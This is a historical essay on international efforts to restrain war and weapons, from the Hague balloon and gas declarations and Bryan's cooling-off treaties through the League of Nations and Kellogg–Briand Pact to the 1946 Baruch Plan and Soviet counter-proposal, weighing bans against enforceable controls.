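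The parties agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied only in wars between parties, and if a state outside the agreement joined such a war, the ban ceased to bind anyone in it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the full text in *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*.

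Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the official record in the Dutch treaty database, shows that the ban was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. France, Germany, Russia and Japan were parties, but Britain was not. The ban therefore covered almost the whole of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in February 1904 and ended with a peace treaty signed the day after the ban expired. Neither side is known to have bombed the other from the air. Both appear to have complied, but they gave up very little by doing so, because neither had an aircraft that could have done much damage.

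States let the ban on attacks from balloons lapse in 1905, but the second Hague conference renewed it two years later, although Spencer (2005) writes in *Bertha von Suttner's Nobel Peace Prize* that states never extended it. Under the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (FCDO, 1910), the renewal was to last until the end of a third peace conference. The First World War broke out before that conference could meet, so the renewal has never expired.

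The renewed ban on bombing from the air hardly mattered, because France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia, which had all accepted the first ban, stayed out of the second. Britain, which relied on its navy to keep enemies away, ratified it in November 1909. Meanwhile, airships and aeroplanes had begun to work. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911. When the European war began in 1914, the ban bound nobody, because it ceased to apply once a state outside the agreement joined the war.

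Nobel had assumed that governments would renew a short promise because keeping it had been easy. This was true of the arbitration treaties, which were about as easy to keep in 1909 as in 1904, but not of the balloon ban. As aircraft improved, governments were giving up more by renouncing air attack, and the sunset clause let them leave just as keeping the promise became a sacrifice.

The declaration on gas had no time limit. Its parties renounced projectiles that have "for their sole purpose the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (Putney, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). The United States refused to sign. Its delegate Alfred Mahan argued that nobody had yet made such a shell, so nobody could know whether it would be crueller than existing weapons.

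The declaration still allowed states to develop and store gas shells, and it arguably did not cover a shell that also scattered metal fragments, since such a shell had more than one purpose. It also did not mention gas released by other means, and in April 1915 the German army released gas from cylinders. A narrow text was easier to agree on in 1899, but the delegates had to imagine the weapon they were describing, and they guessed wrong about how armies would deliver it.

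Von Suttner disliked rules of this kind. In her 1906 lecture she complained that the next Hague conference was virtually a council of war because its programme included naval mines and the bombardment of ports. She argued that delegates who accepted war would modify its methods to keep the system intact. She accepted gradual progress, and quoted with approval President Theodore Roosevelt's remark to her that world peace would come "only step by step", but she objected that these steps did not lead to a court. She may have been right, but the weapons rules do not seem to have prevented the court, since Germany had opposed compulsory arbitration for military reasons.

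### Bryan's cooling-off treaties

William Jennings Bryan, who became US Secretary of State in 1913, turned the idea of a compulsory wait into treaties. The Senate had rejected the British treaty of 1897, and Bryan consulted its Committee on Foreign Relations before presenting his plan to foreign diplomats in April.

Each treaty was between the United States and one other country. As *Bryan Treaties* explains, each side named two members of a permanent commission, one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and those four chose a fifth from a third country. The commission would investigate a dispute and report within a year, and until then neither side could begin hostilities. Afterwards both were free to do as they liked. The wait lasted as long as the investigation, however late in the treaty's life the dispute began. It applied to every dispute, including those over honour. Governments could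 accept this because the commission's report did not bind them.

El Salvador and the United States, which were unlikely to go to war anyway, signed the first Bryan treaty on 7 August 1913. *First Bryan Peace Treaty Is Signed* (2013), a centenary reprint of a *New York Times* report, opens by saying that for five years the two countries "will not go to war without first thinking it over seriously".

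Bryan reported his progress in a telegram to Berlin on 17 August 1914, two weeks after Germany entered the war. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)* (1914) records that eighteen treaties had been ratified (evidently meaning approved by the Senate) the previous Thursday and that four more had been signed. Britain and France had agreed to terms, and Bryan offered Germany the same. The usual final count is about thirty signed treaties, none of them with Germany. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan still wanted to refer the dispute to an investigation. He resigned in June when President Woodrow Wilson preferred a firmer protest.

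The one known use of a Bryan treaty came seventy-five years after the first signatures. In September 1976 agents of Chile's military government killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington. The United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (2006) records that the United States invoked its treaty with Chile in January 1989. Chile then agreed to pay the families without admitting liability, and the commission met only to set the amount, in January 1992. The treaty was useful because it provided a commission that both governments could accept. But the two countries were not about to fight, so the case doesn't show whether a compulsory wait prevents war.

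### Which approach had produced more by August 1914

By August 1914 the campaign for a court had produced more than the campaign for a truce. It had led to a convention, a working office, more than a dozen arbitration awards and an inquiry that helped keep Britain and Russia at peace. No European government had taken up Nobel's one-year truce, and the Senate approved Bryan's first treaties only after the war had begun.

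The campaigners succeeded, however, by giving up most of what they had asked for. Compulsory arbitration failed in Washington in 1897 and at The Hague in 1899 and 1907. The court that governments accepted had no judges of its own and no power over a state that refused to take part, so it was closer to the modest start Nobel proposed than to Gladstone's tribunal. The court also did not lead the great powers to accept compulsory arbitration, and Germany's position had changed little after eight years of experience with it.

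In July 1914 both ideas were available to governments. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia forty-eight hours to accept an ultimatum. Serbia offered to refer the dispute to The Hague or to the great powers, and on 29 July the Tsar suggested to the German emperor that it go to The Hague. Austria-Hungary had already declared war, and Germany did not take up the suggestion.

A binding promise to wait might have helped, because several of the governments were acting in haste and some of their leaders had doubts. But Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, and Münster had refused to give up that head start fifteen years earlier. Nobel's truce would have been a small concession for most of Europe, but Germany would probably have rejected it for the same reason it rejected the court.

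## The League of Nations and the Kellogg–Briand Pact

After the First World War, governments tried both approaches within ten years. The League of Nations, which began work in January 1920, had a council, an assembly, a permanent secretariat and soon a court. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 was a pledge with no institutions to carry it out. Japan and Italy belonged to both and violated their commitments under both in the 1930s, so the same crises tested the two approaches.

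### How the League was meant to keep the peace

The peace treaties of 1919 included the League's founding text, the Covenant. In Article 10, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to protect them from outside attack. This promise resembled the pledge against aggressors that Nobel had proposed in 1893, except that under the Covenant a council of governments would advise members on how to fulfil it.

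Articles 12 to 15 of the Covenant required members to take any dispute that might lead to war to arbitration, to a court or to the Council. The Council had six months to report, and neither side could go to war until three months after the report. If the Council agreed unanimously, not counting the votes of the disputing states, no member could go to war with a state that followed its recommendations. If the Council was divided, members could legally go to war once the three months were over.

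Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the procedure committed an act of war against all the others. They promised to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the offender immediately. The Council would also recommend what armed forces each should contribute, but members did not have to follow the recommendation.

French officials wanted a stronger League, with detailed sanctions and an international force to carry out a court's rulings, according to Jackson, Gorman and colleagues in *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), a debate among historians about the outlawing of war. President Wilson rejected the plan because he thought world opinion would deter lawbreakers better than force. The resulting League had wide scope and elaborate machinery, and its members had accepted deep obligations on paper, but it relied on governments to honour them voluntarily.

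### Unanimity and the missing member

Most League decisions on substantive matters needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. Article 15 excluded the votes of disputing states from the count on reports, but Articles 10 and 11, which covered aggression and threats of war, made no such exception. A state on the Council could therefore block action against itself under those two articles.

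In 1921 the Assembly adopted guidance that let each member judge for itself whether another had broken the Covenant, and let sanctions build up gradually. Members no longer needed a unanimous finding before they acted, but sanctions also stopped being automatic.

The United States never joined the League. The Senate refused consent to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920, largely because of Article 10. Without American participation, a country under a trade embargo could still trade with the world's largest economy, and the British navy, which would have to enforce a blockade, might have to stop American ships. British governments worried about this for the next fifteen years.

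### Two attempts to strengthen the League

The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 was meant to make the guarantee in Article 10 usable. Under its main articles, quoted in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Gibson)* (1924), the Council would have four days after fighting broke out to decide which state was the victim. It could then apply sanctions, fix the forces that each party would supply and appoint a commander. Only states that had kept to agreed limits on their armaments could claim help. In principle, no state would have to fight on another continent. *Time* attributed this limit to the British politician Lord Robert Cecil's wish to overcome American objections to Article 10.

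The United States replied that it could not join the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance because of its constitution and because it was not a member of the League. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, rejected the treaty in July 1924. According to the Wairarapa Age's *English Objections* (1924), he argued that it would require larger British forces, divide the powers into rival groups and turn the League's Council from a consultative body into an executive one.

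Countries that felt more exposed took a different view. Estonia, which bordered the Soviet Union, said it was ready to join. Finland, another Soviet neighbour, thought the draft was too weak. In its reply, printed in the League of Nations' *Treaty of Mutual Assistance*, the Finnish government argued that naming the victim was a finding of fact, which a majority should be able to make. It also asked how the Council could direct a war without a permanent military staff. The states that most wanted the guarantee could contribute least to it, while Britain would have had to supply much of the force and expected to gain little.

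MacDonald then helped to start a second attempt, the Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, which the Assembly adopted in October 1924. It is unrelated to the chemical weapons protocol of 1925. Its drafters closed the Covenant's gap by requiring binding arbitration when the Council was divided. They also got around the unanimity rule by presuming that a state was the aggressor if it went to war after refusing arbitration or rejecting an award, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. A single Council member, who could block a finding of guilt under the Covenant, would instead be able to keep that presumption in place.

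The protocol would take effect only if a disarmament conference agreed on a plan, and the conference it scheduled for 1925 never met. MacDonald lost office within weeks, and the new British government rejected the protocol in March 1925, partly because it feared a clash with the United States. The New Zealand Government's *Memorandum on the Protocol for Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* protested that the British Empire was being hurried into "momentous novel conditions". The Canadian delegate Raoul Dandurand had told the Assembly that his country lived "in a fire-proof house, far from inflammable materials".

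Later that year, Britain accepted a narrower commitment in the Locarno treaties. It promised to defend Germany's borders with France and Belgium, but made no such promise for eastern Europe. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, in breach of Locarno, neither Britain nor France used force to remove them.

### The pledge of 1928

In April 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States renounce war against each other. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, petitions with more than two million signatures urged the American government to accept. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg stalled. A pledge to France alone would have looked like a partial alliance, since it would have barred the United States from using force against France in any European war. In December he instead proposed a treaty open to every state.

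The pact's ban was wider than the Covenant's. Its parties renounced war as an instrument of policy, even when a procedure for settling their dispute had failed. But governments narrowed the ban in diplomatic notes before they signed. Kellogg wrote in June 1928 that every state kept its right of self-defence and alone could decide whether circumstances required war in self-defence. Britain reserved its freedom of action in unnamed regions it considered vital to its safety. Kellogg also told the Senate that the pact did not restrict American action under the Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States claimed a right to police the Western Hemisphere.

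The pact did not define aggression, and no institution had authority to decide whether a claim of self-defence was true. The preamble provided only that a state which resorted to war should lose the benefits of the treaty. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, and within weeks it voted for fifteen new cruisers.

The shallow wording helped the pact spread. It took effect in July 1929, when Japan became the last original signatory to deposit its ratification. Eventually 63 states joined, including the United States, which was never in the League, and the Soviet Union, which did not join the League until 1934.

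Some governments tried to follow the pledge with a second step. From 1929 the League considered amending the Covenant so that it banned the same wars as the pact. Under Article 16, banning more wars would have obliged members to impose sanctions in more cases. Governments that had readily renounced war were unwilling to promise sanctions to enforce that pledge, and they never adopted the amendments.

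### Manchuria

On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China, blew up a short stretch of railway, blamed Chinese troops and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League under Article 11. In October every other member of the Council voted to ask Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but Japan voted against it, so the resolution had no legal force.

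In December the Council agreed, with Japan's consent, to send a commission of inquiry under the British peer Lord Lytton. By the time it reached Manchuria in the spring, Japan had set up a state there called Manchukuo. The commission reported in October 1932, more than a year after the attack. It found that the Japanese operations had not been legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo did not result from a genuine independence movement. The Assembly adopted a report based on these findings in February 1933, with only Japan voting against it, and Japan then gave notice that it would leave the League.

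The inquiry tested a claim of self-defence against evidence, which no party to the pact could do alone, and almost every government accepted the result. But League members imposed no sanctions. Neither side had declared war, which made it easier to treat the fighting as something less than war, and few governments wanted to pay for an embargo during the Depression.

In January 1932 US Secretary of State Henry Stimson responded by telling Japan and China that his government would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the pact. The League's Assembly adopted this policy, known as the Stimson doctrine, in March. Non-recognition was practical because it needed no vote from Japan and each government could apply it without sending troops. It could also make a conquest less profitable, because the conqueror would find it harder to sell what the territory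 produced. Japan nevertheless held Manchuria until 1945.

### Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. This time the other members of the Council agreed within four days that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Italy's vote could not stop the members from acting, because they relied on the guidance of 1921. About fifty states supported sanctions, which began in November.

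The sanctions stopped arms sales and loans to Italy and most imports from it, but they did not cover oil, coal or steel. Britain and France hoped to keep Italy as an ally against Germany, and American companies could have replaced any oil that League members withheld. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December newspapers revealed a plan by the British and French foreign ministers to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Italian forces, which used mustard gas, took the capital in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions in July. Mussolini reportedly later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week.

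If Mussolini was right, the League came closer to reversing Italy's conquest of Ethiopia than the pact did. The pact had no procedure for responding to a violation, and Kellogg, by then out of office, could do little more than cite it. Non-recognition also weakened under pressure when Britain recognised Italian rule over Ethiopia in 1938, hoping for better relations with Mussolini.

### Did the pact end conquest?

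For decades most historians treated the pact as a joke. The American diplomat George Kennan called it "childish, just childish", according to the Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro challenged this view in *The Internationalists* (2017). They argue that before 1928 a state could lawfully go to war over a claimed wrong and keep the land it took. Once war was illegal, in their account, conquest no longer gave a state title to territory, so states had less reason to attempt it.

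Their evidence comes from a dataset of more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014. They give the main results in *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, published in Gulf News, and in their reply to Jackson and colleagues.

| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Territory conquered per year | 295,486 km² | 14,950 km² |
| Average state's yearly risk of losing territory to conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

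Conquests continued between 1929 and 1948 at only a slightly lower rate than before, but Hathaway and Shapiro report that the victors of the Second World War reversed nearly all of those made since 1928. China recovered Manchuria and Ethiopia regained its independence. The Soviet Union was the main exception and kept large gains.

Conquest did decline, but it is doubtful that the decline began in 1928. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, published in *Humanity*, Nicholas Mulder points out that an average for 1816 to 1928 hides a change within that period. He finds only two forcible transfers of territory in the underlying data between March 1921 and April 1928, covering about 2,850 square kilometres in total. On that evidence, the decline can be credited to the League at least as plausibly as to the pact. Seven years is a short time, and the count evidently omits Ibn Saud's conquest of the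 Hejaz in Arabia in 1924–25, but Mulder's figures still make it hard to treat 1928 as the turning point.

The Allies also reversed annexations made before the 1928 pact. Japan lost Taiwan, which it had annexed in 1895, and Korea, which it had annexed in 1910. Stripping a defeated enemy of its empire is an old practice, and the Allies did not need the pact to do it.

Another problem is which events the data count. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) examines attempts at conquest as well as successes. Attempts to take whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to seize small pieces of territory remained common. States increasingly chose places with few people and no garrison, where they might avoid a war. Altman concludes that states now avoid aggression likely to start a war but still try to change borders by force. On his reading, conquest changed because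 war declined, which reverses the order of cause and effect in *The Internationalists*.

Nuclear weapons are one of several other explanations for the decline of war. Their arrival in 1945 fits the figures after 1948 better than a treaty signed twenty years earlier does. They can explain why the great powers have not fought each other directly, but they less easily explain why states without nuclear weapons also conquered less from neighbours without them. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that deterrence and trade mattered, but reply that governments use nuclear weapons to deter attack rather than to take land because they already assume that conquest is wrong. A simpler explanation is that a threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable when a state is defending its own territory.

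American power is another possible explanation for the peace. The historian Stephen Wertheim argues in the *Roundtable XXI-15* debate that the wartime planners of the United Nations wanted an organisation through which the United States and its allies could use force, and that they drew more on the League, the British Empire and the Allied councils of the First World War than on the pact. John Mueller, a political scientist in the same debate, doubts that either American power or the pact was necessary for peace. He thinks the First World War had already turned most of the developed world against war, and that the pact put an existing norm into writing.

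The legal rule, the institution and American power all helped reverse Iraq's August 1990 annexation of Kuwait. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void and then authorised force, and a coalition led by the United States expelled the Iraqi army. Iraq would probably have stayed if the coalition had not used force, but the rule strengthened agreement that it had to leave. Many states refused to recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its claim to four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and Russia also faced sanctions, but neither response made it withdraw.

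### From the pact to Nuremberg and the UN Charter

The pact's influence on law is easier to trace than its influence on behaviour. In 1940 the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht argued that the pact had ended neutral states' duty to treat both sides in a war alike. US Attorney General Robert Jackson used this argument in a 1941 speech to defend American aid to the states fighting Germany.

Jackson became the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried German leaders in 1945 and 1946 for starting wars of aggression, among other crimes. Defence lawyers objected that no treaty had made this a crime when their clients did it. The judges answered that Germany had joined the pact, that wars in breach of it were therefore illegal, and that people who planned such wars were criminals. The last step was disputable, because the pact did not mention crimes or individuals. Mueller thinks the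 Allies would have held the trials even without the pact. That is likely, but they would have had a weaker answer to the defence's main objection.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Its drafters replaced the pact's word "war" with "force", so a government could no longer escape the ban by leaving a war undeclared. They also addressed the pact's other weaknesses. Article 51 allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but requires states to report the measures they take to the Security Council, which can make decisions that bind every member. The drafters replaced the League's general unanimity rule with a veto for five permanent members.

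The Charter thus combined a ban like the pact's with a stronger version of the League's institutions. James Shotwell, a historian who had promoted the pact, wrote an early draft of the Charter in the US State Department in 1942, and Hathaway and Shapiro treat him as the link between the pact and the Charter. But Wertheim notes that Shotwell's draft provided for a directorate of great powers, and that Shotwell had always wanted the pact to be backed by enforceable sanctions.

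### What the pledge was worth

The pact required little of Britain, France and the United States, which already held the territory they wanted, and much more of Japan, Italy and Germany, which did not. Wertheim even suggests that the attempt to freeze existing borders encouraged those three to seize land before it was too late. This is hard to test, since all three had other reasons to expand. But they were among the fifteen governments that signed the pact in 1928, and all three broke it, so the number of signatures on a treaty can be a poor guide to whether states will comply.

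The strongest evidence that the pledge caused a later step is Stimson's note. It cited the pact by name, and the United States could not rely on the Covenant because it had never joined the League. Hathaway and Shapiro doubt that Stimson would have refused recognition without the pact. But in 1915 Bryan, as Secretary of State, had already told Japan that the United States would not recognise any agreement that infringed China's territorial integrity or American treaty rights there. The idea therefore predated the pact, which probably made Stimson's policy broader and easier for other governments to copy.

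The war was the main cause of the much larger step in 1945. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves call the pact the beginning of a process that took two more decades and some 70 million lives to complete. The pact helped by giving governments a legal text to use when they wanted one, but trust built by keeping the first promise played no part. Wertheim observes that the text would have been useless if the Axis had won.

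There is little sign that the pact reduced support for a stronger agreement, as advocates of institutions might fear. Governments had rejected the stronger drafts of 1923 and 1924 before Briand made his offer. The League had the institutions and procedures that the pact lacked, but it still failed in Manchuria and Ethiopia because the states able to stop the aggressors were unwilling to accept the losses and risks of doing so.

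The pact therefore helped lay the groundwork for a settlement after a disaster but did almost nothing to prevent one. Such a pledge is still worth signing when nothing better is available, since it requires little of the states that sign it. But it is a poor model for controlling a danger that states must stop the first time, because the pact's benefits came only after the war it was supposed to prevent.

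## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal of 1946

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan to rid the world of atomic bombs. Both plans included a ban on the weapon and some form of international control, but the two governments disagreed openly about which should come first. The United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone settled how control would work.

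The two sides argued in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created in January 1946. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and four other powers each had a veto.

### Why the Americans thought inspection was not enough

Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. The committee asked five consultants to write a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known. Their plan appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

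The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for a simple ban, but concluded unanimously that it could not provide security. Producing atomic power involves much of the same work as producing a bomb. If governments kept their own atomic plants, the ban would depend on their promises about how they would use the material. Each government would suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

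Inspectors would have found it hard to relieve this suspicion. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the type of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching, and they could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

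The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and do its own research, which would attract able staff. This was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Inspection would also be simpler because no nation could lawfully have such a plant. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a national plant had a peaceful purpose, since its existence would be sufficient warning.

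The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize those on its own territory, but other states would see it happen and have time to respond, if necessary by taking over plants themselves. The consultants therefore relied mainly on early warning and said little about punishment. They also planned to let nations run some reactors on "denatured" fuel, in the mistaken belief that treating the fuel could make it unusable in weapons.

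The consultants' only requirement for the order of steps was that control of raw materials come first. They left the rest of the schedule to negotiators because they thought it might determine whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. They set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still have bomb plants on its territory, a fact that gave the Soviet Union a reason to worry.

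### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Baruch made two changes that mattered to the dispute. First, he demanded that no state be able to veto punishment. He wanted the treaty to set penalties for five offences, from illegally possessing a bomb to wilfully interfering with the authority's work.

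The second change settled when the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, which the consultants had left open. It would do both only after states had put a control system into effective operation and established the punishments. At that point the authority would also have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch told the Commission in *The Baruch Plan* that before a country gave up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

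Zaidi and Dafoe also list an early survey of Soviet uranium among the central elements of Baruch's plan. The idea predated his plan, since the consultants had made raw materials the authority's first task.

### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later, on 19 June, with two papers. The first, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), contained the ban. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, states would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. The second, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), called for committees to work on exchanging scientific information and on controlling atomic energy. The ban did not depend on the committees' success, and the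 Security Council veto would remain.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet government argued that talks could not be fair while one side could use its atomic monopoly to coerce the others.

Gromyko's convention had the form of a minimal first-step treaty, but it would have required a major change from the United States, the only country that had atomic bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have had to change much only if Stalin had intended to comply, and no other government could have checked whether it was complying.

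### Who took the risk at each stage

Baruch left the exact stages to the treaty. The order given here for his plan follows the sequence Acheson's committee suggested: raw materials, then industrial plants, then explosives.

| Step | American plan | Who took the risk | Soviet plan | Who took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States ratify a charter that sets the authority's powers, stages and penalties | Soviet Union, which would lose its veto over punishment | States ratify a ban on making, storing and using atomic weapons | United States, the only state with bombs |
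| 2 | The authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Soviet Union, which would reveal its mines while the United States could still make bombs | States destroy all bombs within three months | United States, with no inspectors to watch the Soviet programme |
| 3 | The authority takes over dangerous plants and builds more in other countries | Both: the United States would hand over plants, and the Soviet Union would admit foreign managers | States pass laws against violations within six months | United States, because each government would police itself |
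| 4 | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock, and the authority has full information on how to produce atomic energy | United States, but with controls already working | Committees work out a system of control | United States until they agreed, then also the Soviet Union if the system included inspection |

Each government was asking the other to take the first serious risk. The United States could have abandoned its own plan after the second step, having given up little and gained a map of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this option a "hidden U.S. veto". American bombers could have used such a map to find targets, and some American generals in these years wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb.

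The early steps would require the United States to reveal some secret information for the talks to make sense. Acheson's committee estimated that this information might save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb within five years.

Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe while Stalin's bomb programme continued in secret. The United States could probably have rebuilt its stock before the Soviet Union finished its first bomb, because the stock was small, with fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, and Gromyko's ban covered weapons but not the plants that made their material. This protection would have weakened every year as the Soviet programme advanced.

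### From the debate to the Soviet bomb

In July the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, attacked a ban without controls by listing earlier bans that had failed. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, another press report, he pointed out that states had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925 against gas and bacteria, yet the major powers had kept doing research on these weapons and had large stocks during the war. Gromyko cited the same agreements as precedents for his convention. The two men could draw opposite conclusions from them because van Kleffens judged the old bans by whether states had stopped preparing for gas warfare, which the protocol had never required.

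Gromyko defended his order of steps again in a speech on 31 July. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

American critics thought that Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that other states could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided. He also objected to the stages, telling Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before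 deciding whether to play. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, similarly asked why the Americans should go on making bombs for most of the transition.

The Soviet position began to change in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change through cables from Stalin's personal papers. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, then in New York, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later.

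On 14 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution that called for conventions on inspection and control, which would include a ban on atomic weapons. Both governments had now endorsed the ban and the controls in principle, but they had not agreed on which would take effect first, who would run the plants or whether the veto would apply.

Baruch nevertheless wanted a vote before the year ended. In his final text, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946), he accepted that outlawing the bomb was essential but insisted that a ban alone would protect nobody. On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, and because he could use it when the report reached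 the Security Council, the vote brought an agreement no closer.

The talks continued for more than two years. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspection rules but wanted governments to keep their own plants, and the Western majority found the rules too weak. In June 1948 the Soviet delegate still called a ban "the most important and urgent" problem before the United Nations, according to the record of a Security Council meeting. That autumn the Soviet Union changed its position and offered to bring a ban and a control treaty into force at the same time. The majority again refused, mainly because the proposed controls had not improved.

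The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The consultants had expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but it changed in less than three and a half. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs.

### Three explanations for the failure

One explanation is that Stalin would not have accepted either order of steps. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway thinks Stalin's diplomacy was meant to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. On this view, Stalin needed a reasonable-looking alternative to the Baruch Plan whether or not he wanted an agreement. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

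The cables alone do not prove this. In those that Holloway describes, Stalin never rules out a settlement, and he approves of inspection. Gromyko's comment is a recollection from old age, published after the talks had become a famous failure. The Soviet programme's continuation during the talks is not strong evidence either, because the American programme continued too. In July 1946, while the Commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

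Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who used both American and Soviet records, similarly describe Stalin as treating scientific exchange chiefly as a way to extract secrets. He also disliked having foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. He would probably have refused any system intrusive enough to satisfy the Americans, but historians cannot know how he would have answered a better offer, because he never received one.

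A second explanation blames Baruch's terms. The best evidence for it comes from American records, which Gregg Herken used in *The Winning Weapon*, first published before the Soviet archives opened. The American records show that Truman regretted appointing Baruch, and that Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he left himself little room to compromise. *Time* reported that many foreign delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic" within days of his speech.

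American records can show that Baruch made an agreement harder to reach, but not that Stalin would have accepted the plan without his changes. Several Soviet objections applied equally to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Its plan would also have required a survey of Soviet uranium first, placed foreign managers in Soviet plants and let the United States keep making bombs in the meantime. Skobeltsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice, and removing Baruch's penalties would not have changed that expectation.

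Many American officials shared Baruch's reluctance to give up the bomb. They thought that it deterred a Soviet attack and gave the United States influence in negotiations, and they doubted that the Soviet Union could build one soon. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. If so, a more flexible delegate might have made the United States look more reasonable without producing a treaty.

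The third explanation is that the order of steps was the real obstacle. In "The Quest for Security" (1974), the historian Barton Bernstein argued from American documents that neither government would take the risks the other required. The two plans fit his account. Even two governments that sincerely wanted to abolish the bomb might have failed to agree on who should be vulnerable first, since only one had any bombs.

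The Soviet offer of 1948 to do both things at once is a partial test of this explanation. If the order had been the only obstacle, the offer should have brought the two sides much closer, but they went on arguing about ownership, inspection and the veto. The test is imperfect because the Soviet Union was by then blockading the western sectors of Berlin, and its offer may have been no more sincere than the American negotiations of 1946.

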